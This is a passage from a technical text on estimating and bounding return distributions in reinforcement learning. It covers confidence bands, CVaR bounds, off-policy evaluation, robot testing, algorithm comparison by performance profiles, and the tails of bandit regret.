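The examples so far have used exact return curves, but an engineer has to estimate them from a limited number of episodes. The simplest estimate is the empirical CDF, whose height at t is the share of observed returns that are at most t. If 47 of 1,000 episodes return −20 or less, the empirical CDF's height at −20 is 0.047.

### How many episodes a tail needs

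The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error of this estimate along the whole curve. With n independent episodes, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true CDF lies everywhere within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the empirical one. The region between these limits is a confidence band. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the return distribution. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the half-width is 0.043. This locates the median fairly well, but it can't resolve a 1% tail, because an estimated probability of 0.01 could then mean a true probability anywhere from 0 to 0.053.

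The band has the same width everywhere, although random error is smaller near the ends of the curve. The standard deviation of a probability p estimated from n episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 episodes, this is 0.016 at the median and 0.003 at 1%. An engineer who chooses a single threshold before testing can therefore use a much narrower interval. For example, ten crashes in 1,000 episodes give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the crash probability. The band is for an engineer who wants to look at the curve before choosing thresholds.

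A test often produces no crashes. If the crash probability is p, the chance of n episodes without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n episodes without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash probability is about 3/n.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Whole CDF within 0.05 | 738 |
| Whole CDF within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| Crash probability below 1% | 299, all without a crash |
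| Crash probability below 0.1% | 2,995, all without a crash |
| Crash probability below one in a million | About 3 million, all without a crash |

Testing whole episodes soon becomes impractical for disasters that must be extremely rare. A thousand crash-free episodes rule out a crash rate of 1%, but a policy that crashes in 0.1% of episodes would pass the same test 37% of the time.

CVaR is harder to bound than a probability because it depends on how bad the unseen outcomes are. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) explains that no finite sample can bound CVaR without some prior limit on the tail, because the distribution could always include an arbitrarily large loss so rare that the sample would probably miss it. The mean has the same problem, but VaR doesn't, because it ignores the size of losses beyond the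 quantile.

The CVaR bound moves a share ε of the probability to the worst possible outcome, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is the half-width of a one-sided DKW band. Suppose 1,000 episodes of policy B produce 50 crashes at −20 and 950 returns of 12. The estimated CVaR at 10% is −4, and ε is 0.039 for δ = 0.05. If −20 is the worst possible return, CVaR is at least −16.4 with 95% confidence. If a return of −100 is possible, the bound drops to −47.3, even though no episode returned less than −20.

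The number of episodes needed also depends on the level α. At α = 1%, this method gives no useful bound on CVaR with fewer than 14,979 episodes. For VaR at the same level, 299 episodes are enough, because the lowest return among them is then a valid lower bound.

### Using data from another policy

A hospital that can't test a new treatment policy can estimate its results from existing records. Off-policy evaluation does this by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would have produced more often. The weight of an episode is

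w = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action taken / old policy's probability of it)

The usual method multiplies each return by its weight and averages the results, which corrects only the mean. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead apply the weights to the CDF:

estimated F(t) = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of episodes with return at most t)

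Suppose a warehouse robot took a long route in 25 of 100 recorded episodes, with one crash, and a short route in the other 75, with nine crashes. The old policy chose the long route with probability 0.25, and the new one would choose it with probability 0.75. Each long-route episode therefore gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each short-route episode gets a weight of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The estimated crash probability under the new policy is (1 × 3 + 9 × 1/3)/100 = 6%, compared with 10% in the records.

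The method needs the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. It doesn't need the Markov assumption or a model of the environment. The weights average 1 in expectation but not in every sample, so the estimated CDF can rise above 1. Analysts can cap it at 1 or divide by the sum of the weights. Either change introduces some bias, which disappears as data accumulate.

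The DKW inequality doesn't directly apply here because the steps of the estimated CDF have unequal heights. Chandak and colleagues choose several returns as key points and calculate a confidence interval for the CDF at each one, dividing the allowed error probability δ among them. Since a CDF never falls, a lower limit at one point also applies to all higher returns, and an upper limit to all lower returns, so together the limits form a band.

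The band then gives a bound on any risk measure. For a lower bound on the mean, VaR or CVaR, the analyst uses the highest curve in the band, since it puts the most probability on low returns. All the bounds hold at once because they come from the same band.

In tests on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a grid world, these bounds on the mean were competitive with a method designed only for the mean. The variance bounds often needed about a tenth as much data as a specialised method. The bounds on CVaR and variance shrank more slowly than those on the median. In another test, where users' interests changed over time, a band that ignored the change did not contain the future return curve.

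Huang and colleagues (2021) prove an inequality like DKW's for the reweighted CDF in contextual bandits, which are tasks with one decision per episode. For the two routes, it guarantees an error of at most about 0.34 from 1,000 recorded episodes, compared with 0.043 from 1,000 episodes of the new policy itself. The guarantee is conservative, since the typical error in the estimated crash probability is only about 0.01 if the routes' true crash rates match those in the example.

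They also show that if returns lie in a range of width D and the estimated CDF is everywhere within ε of the true one, the estimated mean is within Dε of its true value and the estimated CVaR at level α is within Dε/α. At α = 5%, the error bound for CVaR is therefore 20 times the bound for the mean. VaR, which is a quantile, has no such bound. For example, Policy B's 5% quantile is −20, but it would be 12 if the policy's crash rate were 4.9%.

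### Why long episodes are harder

Weights multiply from step to step, so they become extreme in long episodes. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the old policy takes that action 95% of the time. The two policies are very similar, yet only about one in 28,500 of the old policy's 200-step episodes matches the new policy at every step. That episode gets a weight of about 28,500, and the others get zero.

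Huang and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper on MDPs that this problem is partly unavoidable. For large enough samples, no estimator can guarantee an expected error in the CDF smaller than a constant times

√(E[w²]/n)

across all tasks. In the example, E[w²] is also about 28,500, so reducing this expression to 0.1 would take 2.85 million recorded episodes. For CVaR, the limit is larger by a factor of D/α.

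The analyst can reduce the error by choosing which side of the curve to estimate. Adding up the weights of returns at or below t estimates F(t). Adding up the weights of returns above t estimates S(t), and subtracting that from 1 gives a second estimate of F(t). The two estimates of F(t) can differ greatly. Suppose that by chance the warehouse records contain 30 long-route episodes with one crash and 70 short-route episodes with eight crashes. Weighting the crashes gives a crash probability of 5.7%. Weighting the successes gives a success probability of 107.7%, and so a crash probability of −7.7%. Weighting the rarer outcomes directly is usually better. Huang and colleagues also combine the two estimates by using whichever has the lower estimated variance at each t.

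A doubly robust estimator goes further by adding a model of the environment. For a single decision, the estimate for each recorded episode is

model's prediction for the new policy + w × (observed result − model's prediction for the recorded action)

Here the result is 1 if the return is at most t and 0 otherwise. The weights now multiply only the model's errors, so a good model removes much of the noise. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is bad, provided the old policy's probabilities are correct. For longer episodes, the method applies a similar correction at every step.

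On one bandit dataset, the model predicted well, and the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as reweighting alone. On another, the model was poor when data were scarce, and the doubly robust estimator did worse until the sample grew. In the MDP experiments, a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator with 200 steps per episode, the doubly robust estimator had lower error than reweighting in every case. With very few episodes, the model alone sometimes had even lower error.

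Even a perfect model leaves some error. It removes the noise from the old policy's choice of actions, but not the noise from randomness in the environment, which the weights still multiply.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, use a neural network to learn the quantile function from recorded data. They show that estimating the whole distribution requires no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. But accuracy still varies along the curve. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, for quantile methods, the bound on the error at a given percentile also depends on how densely returns fall there. Returns are sparse in the tails, so the estimates are least certain in the part of the curve that matters most to a risk-averse user.

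### Robot tests with a few dozen runs

Roboticists often test a policy fewer than 50 times because each run takes time and someone has to reset the equipment. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of a robot's performance from samples this small. It calculates only the upper side of the band, the side that matters for safety, and replaces the DKW formula with an exact one from the 1950s. With 40 runs at 95% confidence, the exact formula lowers the margin from about 0.194 to 0.189. Even if none of the 40 runs falls below a safety threshold, the band allows a failure probability of up to 19%. An engineer who had fixed that threshold in advance could claim a limit of about 7% from the same runs.

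The method was tested on five simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube and hanging up a tool, after the colours of objects or surroundings were changed. For each task, 100 bounds were calculated, each from 40 runs. The bounds on the CDF held between 91% and 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%, whereas the plain empirical curve was too optimistic about half the time. The colour changes badly hurt performance on two tasks and had little effect on the other three, which would have been hard to predict without testing.

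A real robot tried to pour ice from a red cup. It succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts with another red object in view and in 38 of 50 without one. The 95% lower bounds on its success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%, respectively. A user who requires a 60% success rate could therefore approve the robot only for settings with no other red object in view.

These guarantees require the engineer to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a lucky streak more likely to end the test. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a test that allows early stopping when comparing two policies, so an easy comparison needs fewer runs than a close one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to scores other than success or failure.

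### Choosing the best of many policies

Testing many candidates and keeping the best creates a similar problem. Suppose 20 policies all have a true crash rate of 10%, and an engineer runs each one 30 times. Each policy has only a 4% chance of avoiding a crash in all 30 episodes, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 58%. The usual calculation would then put that policy's crash rate below 9.5%, when it is actually 10%.

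To keep the overall error probability at δ when choosing among m policies, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager calculate each policy's bound with a smaller error probability:

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

For 20 policies and an overall error probability of δ = 5%, the error probability allowed for each policy is about 0.26%. This raises the upper confidence limit on the crash probability of a policy with 30 crash-free episodes from 9.5% to 18%.

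Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each plan 30 times, chose the one with the best bound on VaR, and repeated the whole experiment 500 times. They wanted the chosen plan's bound to hold at least 80% of the time, and it did so only with the correction. If all the policies face the same random events, their results are not independent, and the engineer should use the slightly stricter error probability δ/m.

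All these bounds describe performance under the tested conditions. If an engineer can assume that the real CDF is never more than 0.05 above the simulator's, adding 0.05 to the upper edge of the band keeps the guarantee, but it is hard to know whether 0.05 is enough.

### Sampling the steps that affect the tail

Complete runs are an inefficient way to study rare failures, because most of them never reach the situations where failures begin. Some simulators can start from any state, and an evaluator can similarly give a language model a prompt from the middle of a task. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, work out which of these situations to sample in order to estimate a fixed policy's CVaR as accurately as possible. Their method has four steps:

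1. Sample every state–action pair the same small number of times and fit a model of what happens next.
2. Use the model to estimate the return distribution and the quantile that marks off the worst α share.
3. For each sampled outcome, calculate how much it would change the estimated CVaR, adding up its effects at every stage where that pair can occur.
4. Spend most of the remaining budget in proportion to the standard deviation σ of these effects, and spread the rest evenly.

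If pair g has n_g samples, the variance of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of σ_g²/n_g over all pairs. With two pairs whose σ values are 1 and 3, splitting N samples equally gives a variance of 20/N. Giving the second pair three-quarters of the samples lowers the variance to 16/N.

The first step has a cost, and its small samples can miss a rare disaster. The method would then give too few samples to the very pair that causes the disaster. An "anchored" version reduces this risk by averaging the shares from step four with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. The table gives squared error relative to equal sampling in a controlled test with ten pairs:

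| | One pair determines the tail | All pairs matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-Influence Sampling | 0.16–0.22 | 4.3–5.4 |
| Anchored version | 0.27–0.37 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Complete runs | 1.1–1.2 | 0.95–1.0 |

Targeting the tail greatly reduces error when one pair produces most of it, but wastes samples when equal sampling is already best. In a cliff-walking task, the squared error was 76% lower than with complete runs that used the same amount of sampling.

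The language-model tests used stored responses rather than live queries. In one test, each of six models answered hard multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence, then reviewed each answer up to five times. The goal was to estimate the average score in the worst 10% of runs on each question. The basic method had a larger error than equal sampling for two of the six models because its first samples had missed rare outcomes. The anchored version had a squared error 6% to 9% as large as that of equal sampling, and it was the most accurate method for five of the six models.

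Another test used numerical questions about financial reports. With six calls per run, the anchored version's squared error for the model Phi-4-mini was 29% to 64% of the squared error of complete runs. With three calls per run, complete runs were better for Qwen3-4B, which rarely made mistakes.

Targeting the tail isn't always necessary. If the probability of anything less than the maximum return is below α, the worst α share contains every imperfect outcome, and

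CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) × maximum return)/α

For policy B at 10%, this gives (10.4 − 0.9 × 12)/0.1 = −4, as before. In this case, the samples that best estimate the mean also best estimate CVaR. On the financial questions, where errors were often this rare, an anchored version that targeted the mean was more accurate in 15 of 16 settings. On the multiple-choice questions, where the scoring rule made confident mistakes nearly worthless, targeting the tail was more accurate in 23 of 24 settings.

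### Can a noisy tail mislead more than the mean?

One objection to using tail estimates is that they are so noisy that the mean, which is less informative but more accurate, would lead to better decisions. In the formula above, any error in policy B's estimated mean produces an error ten times as large in its CVaR at the 10% level.

The sample CVaR is noisier than the sample mean, but it can still rank two policies more reliably if they differ much more in CVaR than in mean. B's mean is 0.4 higher than A's, while its CVaR at 10% is 14 lower. Suppose an engineer runs B for 100 episodes and already knows that A always returns 10. The sample mean correctly ranks B above A only if B crashes at most six times, which happens in 77% of such tests. The sample CVaR correctly ranks B below A if B crashes at least once, which happens in 99.4% of them.

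The objection is much stronger when failures are so rare that the sample may contain none. If B crashed in only 0.1% of episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes would contain no crash 37% of the time. The estimated mean and the estimated CVaR at 1% would then both be 12. The true mean would be 11.97, so that error is trivial, but the true CVaR would be 8.8. An engineer who relied on the tail estimate would wrongly conclude that B was better than A even in its worst 1% of episodes.

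Using the mean doesn't always avoid this problem. If the rare crash returned −20,000 instead of −20, the true mean would be about −8, but the same crash-free test would still give an estimate of 12. The mean is the safer guide only when the unseen losses are too small to affect it much, which a test without crashes can't establish.

A sensible compromise is to choose a tail level that the sample is large enough to estimate, and to base decisions on a confidence bound rather than the estimate alone. With 1,000 episodes, an engineer might use CVaR at 10% or the probability of crossing one safety threshold. Assessing rarer outcomes requires other evidence, such as a model of how crashes happen or a simulator that can start from dangerous states.

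### A band for the difference

More data narrows the bands around two return curves, but in the ten-value example the harm probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 even if both curves were known exactly. With 1,000 separate episodes of each policy, sampling error can raise the upper limit to about 0.89, and a million episodes would only bring it back towards 0.8.

Paired runs avoid this problem. If an engineer uses common random numbers and draws new ones for each pair, the observed values of D are independent, and the DKW inequality applies to them directly. Under the shifted coupling, 1,000 pairs would give an estimated harm probability near 0.8 with a margin of 0.043.

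The pairs have to come from the coupling the engineer cares about, because collecting more pairs can't correct for the wrong coupling. For AI agents that use external tools, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a paired run as a coupling in which both versions receive the same task and the same external responses, while each language model samples its outputs independently.

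Hospital records contain no such pairs. We can estimate the new policy's return curve by reweighting the records, but learning about D still requires a causal model or the Makarov bounds.

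## Comparing learning algorithms by score profiles and regret tails

A researcher who compares learning algorithms, rather than finished policies, gets one random outcome from each training run. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, so most papers use only a few runs per task. The researcher also has to combine scores from tasks that use different scales.

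### Performance profiles

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend plotting all the results as a tail function. They first rescale the scores. On Atari games, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an average human scores 1. With M tasks and N training runs on each, the performance profile is

S(τ) = (number of runs that score above τ)/(MN)

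A higher curve is better. A single outlier run can change the curve's height by at most 1/(MN) at any threshold, but can change the mean by any amount.

A stratified bootstrap estimates how much the curve might change with new training runs. It draws N runs at random from each task's N runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the profile from all the draws. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the heights at each threshold form a confidence band. Unlike a DKW band, this band covers each threshold separately, so the chance that it contains the whole true curve can be well below 95%. The bootstrap also treats the tasks as fixed, so the band doesn't indicate how the algorithm would do on new tasks.

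### The Atari 100k study

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Researchers commonly compared algorithms by their median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game, whereas most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. They scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training, then drew small sets of these runs to see what a researcher with less computing power might have reported.

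The medians varied so much that the published ranking was unreliable. DER, for example, may be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published median. Detecting a 25% improvement with medians took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

Small samples also bias the median. Suppose each of three games gives a score of 1 in 30% of training runs and 0 otherwise. The average score for each game is 0.3, so the true median across games is 0.3. With one run per game, the sample median is 1 if at least two runs score 1, which has a probability of 0.216, and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.216. In the Atari study, SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over DrQ.

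Some of the reported progress came from a change in scoring. CURL's published results used the maximum over evaluations instead of performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean as a single summary number. It drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median for a similarly precise estimate, but dropping the bottom quarter makes it unsuitable for measuring rare failures.

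On the larger Atari benchmark, the profiles for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimiser overlap substantially, although researchers had considered C51 much better. IQN has the higher curve at scores above about 2, and a simplified version of Rainbow has the higher curve at lower scores, so the ranking depends on whether a user cares more about achieving excellent scores or avoiding poor ones. Agarwal and colleagues note that stochastic dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks.

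### Average probability of improvement

When two profiles cross, a researcher can ask how often one algorithm beats the other on the same task. The average probability of improvement is

(1/M) × Σ P(X_m > Y_m)

where X_m and Y_m are the scores of separate runs of the two algorithms on task m. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm called UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, an algorithm it was supposed to improve on. Many other published improvements had probabilities of only 50–70%.

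Rescaling a task's scores doesn't affect this measure, because it doesn't change which of two runs scored higher. But the measure ignores the size of each win and, like any win probability, can rank three algorithms in a cycle.

### Pooling, rescaling and tuning

Suppose a benchmark has two games. Algorithm X always scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, algorithm Y does the reverse, and algorithm Z scores 1 in half of its runs on each game. All three have the same performance profile. A user who needs the second game can choose Y or retrain Z until a run succeeds, but retraining X will not help.

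Pooling is sometimes the right choice. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) recommends the pooled tail of bad outcomes for a decision-maker who faces a stream of cases. By the same reasoning, a performance profile suits someone who will run an algorithm on many tasks like the benchmark's. Someone with only one task needs the curve for that task.

The ranking of algorithms also depends on the choice of tasks and the scaling of scores. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that a benchmark with many variants of one game favours algorithms that are good at that game. They also warn against averaging the ratios of algorithms' scores. Suppose X scores 10 and 20 on two games and Y scores 20 and 10. Dividing by X's scores gives Y an average of 1.25 and X an average of 1, but dividing by Y's scores reverses the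 ranking.

Jordan and colleagues use CDFs to put the scores on a common scale. A run's new score is the share of reference runs that scored no higher. The reference runs come from a weighted mixture of the algorithms being compared. They set the weights using a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the task and reference algorithm that give it the worst score. This is meant to stop an algorithm from ranking higher because of a convenient choice of tasks.

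They are also concerned about tuning. Researchers often try many settings, keep the best, and report new runs with only those settings. In an extreme case, an algorithm's settings could include every parameter of its policy. All the learning would then happen during tuning, and every reported run would look excellent. Jordan and colleagues instead draw the settings at random for each run, so the score distribution reflects how hard they are to choose.

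Some papers from 2026 still use very small samples. For example, Sakib's experiments with language agents used three seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow.

### Reproducibility of returns

A run's score is usually an average over episodes, which can hide an unreliable policy. Suppose every training run produced policy B, which returns 12 in 95% of episodes and −20 in the other 5%. Averages over 100 episodes would mostly fall between 9 and 12, so the −20 returns would not appear in the score profile.

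Flageat and colleagues propose comparing policies by their reproducibility as well, meaning how similar a policy's returns are from one episode to the next. They measure this by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a return from the policy's median return. They then rank policies by

mean return − α × MAD

where the user chooses α. They call this a lower confidence bound, but it isn't a confidence bound in the statistical sense, because running more episodes doesn't bring it closer to the mean.

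They also modified the evolution-strategies method to favour candidates with a small standard deviation over 32 episodes. On HalfCheetah with noisy actions, this reduced the MAD from 182 to 134. TD3, a standard algorithm, had a MAD of 139 without this change. Soft actor-critic had the highest MAD in this test (210), but the lowest (126) when the noise affected the policy's parameters instead of its actions. A policy's reproducibility therefore depends on the task and the kind of noise as well as the algorithm.

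Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because outliers barely affect it, but crashes are often outliers. Because 95% of policy B's returns equal its median of 12, its MAD is zero, and B ranks above the constant policy A for every α. Similarly, the breakfast robot's MAD would be the same however badly it burned the eggs on 15% of mornings. Crashes do increase the standard deviation, which is about 7 for B, so subtracting even 6% of it from the mean ranks A above B.

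### Two ways to calculate regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between actions, called arms, without knowing their reward distributions. A doctor choosing treatments for a series of patients faces a similar problem. The doctor learns about a treatment by trying it, but patients given a worse treatment can expect less benefit.

Regret here is the learner's shortfall compared with always choosing the best arm, not the feeling described by regret theory. Theorists usually calculate it from mean rewards:

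R(T) = Σ N_i(T) × Δ_i

N_i(T) is the number of times the learner plays arm i in T rounds, and Δ_i is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and arm i's. Another way to measure regret is to subtract the rewards the learner actually received from T times the best arm's mean reward.

Both definitions of regret have the same average, but the second includes noise that the learner can't control. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a learner that plays the best arm in all 10,000 rounds has zero regret by the first definition. Its regret by the second has a standard deviation of 100 and exceeds 100 in about 16% of runs. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) uses mean rewards for this reason. The choice of definition matters much less for very large regrets, since the chance that noise alone adds at least 1,000 in this example is less than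 e⁻⁵⁰.

Under either definition the benchmark is a constant, so the distribution of regret is well defined without assuming a coupling. The tail function, P(R(T) > x), gives the probability that regret exceeds x. A lower curve is better because regret is a loss.

### Why the lowest expected regret comes with a heavy tail

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 how small expected regret can be for a learner that does reasonably well on every problem in a given class. Such a learner must play each worse arm a number of times that grows like log T. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is about 2 ln(T)/Δ² plays, which is about 28 in a million rounds when Δ = 1. Two well-known algorithms achieve this minimum. KL-UCB plays the arm with the highest plausible mean, and Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far.

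Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that this efficiency has a cost. For normal rewards and many other continuous distributions, any algorithm that achieves the minimum has

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation ignores constants and slowly growing factors. Expected regret is the area under the tail function, and the area under 1/x from 1 to T is ln T. A tail of 1/x is therefore about as heavy as logarithmic expected regret allows. The average squared regret grows roughly in proportion to T.

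Very large regret usually arises as follows:

1. The best arm gives unusually low rewards the first few times the learner plays it, so its estimated mean falls below the second-best arm's.
2. The learner switches to the second-best arm and soon has an accurate estimate of it.
3. The best arm's estimate can't recover unless the learner plays that arm again, and an efficient algorithm plays an apparently worse arm only about log T times.
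4. If those few plays also go badly, the learner stays with the wrong arm for most of the T rounds.

The probability of n unlucky draws falls exponentially with n. Only about log T of them are needed here, so their probability falls only as a power of T. A learner could also go wrong by overestimating the worse arm, but it would keep playing that arm, so the unlucky draws would have to continue for a number of plays proportional to T. Fan and Glynn prove that when regret is very large, the estimates for the worse arms are almost always accurate.

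The exponent depends on how low the best arm's early rewards can be. Suppose the two arms have normal rewards with means of 1 and 0, and the best arm's early rewards average z, which is below 0. The probability is then about T to the power −(1 − z)²/z². For z = −1 the exponent is −4, and in a run of a million rounds it takes about 28 early draws with that average. For z = −3 the exponent is −1.8, and three draws are enough. As z falls further, the exponent approaches −1.

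Rewards of 0 or 1 can't be arbitrarily bad, so the regret tail is lighter. Its exponent is about −1.4 if the arms succeed 80% and 68% of the time, and it gets closer to −1 as the arms become more similar.

Wrong assumptions about the rewards make the tail heavier. If the variance is twice what KL-UCB assumes, the tail falls like 1/√x, and expected regret grows at least roughly like √T instead of log T. Positive correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect. In simulations with arms with means 0.1 and 0, the tail exponents approached the predicted values.

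Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b makes the regret tail 1/x^(1+b) or lighter. Doubling exploration gives a tail of about 1/x² or lighter, but also roughly doubles the expected regret. With the extra exploration, expected regret also stays logarithmic if the true variance is up to 1 + b times the assumed variance.

### Trading expected regret for a lighter tail

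Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, show that no algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every fixed problem can have an exponentially small risk of very large regret. They therefore accept more regret on easy problems. A standard upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's estimated mean and plays the arm with the highest total. They replace the bonus

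σ√(η ln T/n) with σ√(ηT ln T)/n

Here n is the number of times the learner has played the arm, σ describes the noise, and η is a tuning constant. The new bonus is √(T/n) times the standard one. With T = 10,000, it is 100 times as large after one play and 10 times as large after 100 plays. For roughly the first √T rounds, the learner tries both arms whatever rewards it sees, so a few bad draws can't rule out the best arm.

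| | Standard bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret on a fixed problem | About log T | About √T |
| Expected regret on the hardest problem | About √T | About √T |
| Highest probability of regret proportional to T | A power of 1/T | exp(−c√T) |

Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with expected regret of about √T on the hardest problem can improve on the rate in the last cell. But these rates describe very long runs. With two arms, σ = 1, η = 4 and T = 10,000, their explicit upper bound on the probability exceeds 1 for every regret below about 4,860, so simulations are more informative at that scale.

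They simulated 500 rounds with two arms, whose mean rewards were 0.2 and 0.8, and ran each algorithm 5,000 times. Always playing the better arm would earn 400 on average, and always playing the worse one would earn 100. With small bonuses, the standard algorithms produced a distinct group of runs with totals around 100, while the new version produced almost none. Reward noise adds a standard deviation of only about 22 to these totals, far too small to explain the gap between 100 and 400.

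A simulation with four arms, with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, shows that too much caution reduces total reward. The table gives average total reward for different values of κ, which scales the bonus. For Thompson sampling, κ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise.

| κ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, standard bonus | 339 | 349 | 360 | 369 |
| Thompson sampling | 341 | 350 | 360 | 365 |
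| UCB, new bonus | 371 | 361 | 339 | 310 |

The algorithms use κ differently, so the fair comparison is between the best results in each row. The best average rewards are almost equal, at 369 for the standard bonus and 371 for the new one. The lighter tail came with almost no loss of average reward here, but only when κ was well chosen. At κ = 0.8, the new version explored so much that its average reward was only 310.

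In 2023, Simchi-Levi and colleagues worked out the intermediate cases. Suppose expected regret on any fixed problem grows no faster than about T^β, where β is between 0 and 1/2. The smallest achievable probability of a regret above x is then roughly exp(−T^β) if the learner knows T in advance, and exp(−x^β) if it doesn't. For a million rounds and a regret above 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

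| β | Expected regret | Tail probability, T known | Tail probability, T unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | e⁻³² | e⁻¹⁰ |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | e⁻¹⁰⁰ |

When T is known, the exponent matches the expected regret because both depend on how often the learner tests an arm that looks worse. A learner that tests more often loses more reward, but it also takes a longer run of bad luck to make the best arm look worse. A learner that doesn't know T must spread its tests over time. After x rounds it has made only about x^β tests, and a mistake that lasts x rounds can already produce a regret of about x.

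### Regret tails for general rewards

Fan and Glynn's exact results cover families of distributions with one unknown parameter, such as normal rewards with a known variance. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes. It proves that, for a version of KL-UCB that still achieves the smallest possible expected regret, the tail of the regret distribution is no heavier than about 1/x.

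This upper bound matches the known lower bound for classes where the best arm's early draws can make the two arms almost equally hard to tell apart, as with normal rewards. Panda and Agrawal also find the exact exponent when rewards can take only a fixed, finite set of values. For rewards known only to lie between 0 and 1, the upper and lower bounds still differ. With arms that succeed 80% and 68% of the time, the tail exponent is exactly −1.4 if all rewards are known to be 0 or 1. If only the range is known, the bounds place the exponent between −1.4 and −1.

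The gap can be much wider. If the best arm always gives a reward of exactly 1, its early rewards can't be unusually low, so the usual cause of large regret disappears. The general upper bound is still about 1/x because it doesn't use this fact about the arm.

These results describe what happens as T grows. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) gives tail guarantees for a finite number of rounds when rewards are light-tailed but the learner doesn't know their scale.

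A learner with low regret can also make very different choices from one run to the next. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies the standard deviation, across runs, of the number of times a learner plays each arm. If two treatments are equally good, for example, regret is zero however a trial divides its patients between them. One trial might give nearly everyone the first treatment and a repeat might give nearly everyone the second, so each would have little data for comparing the two.
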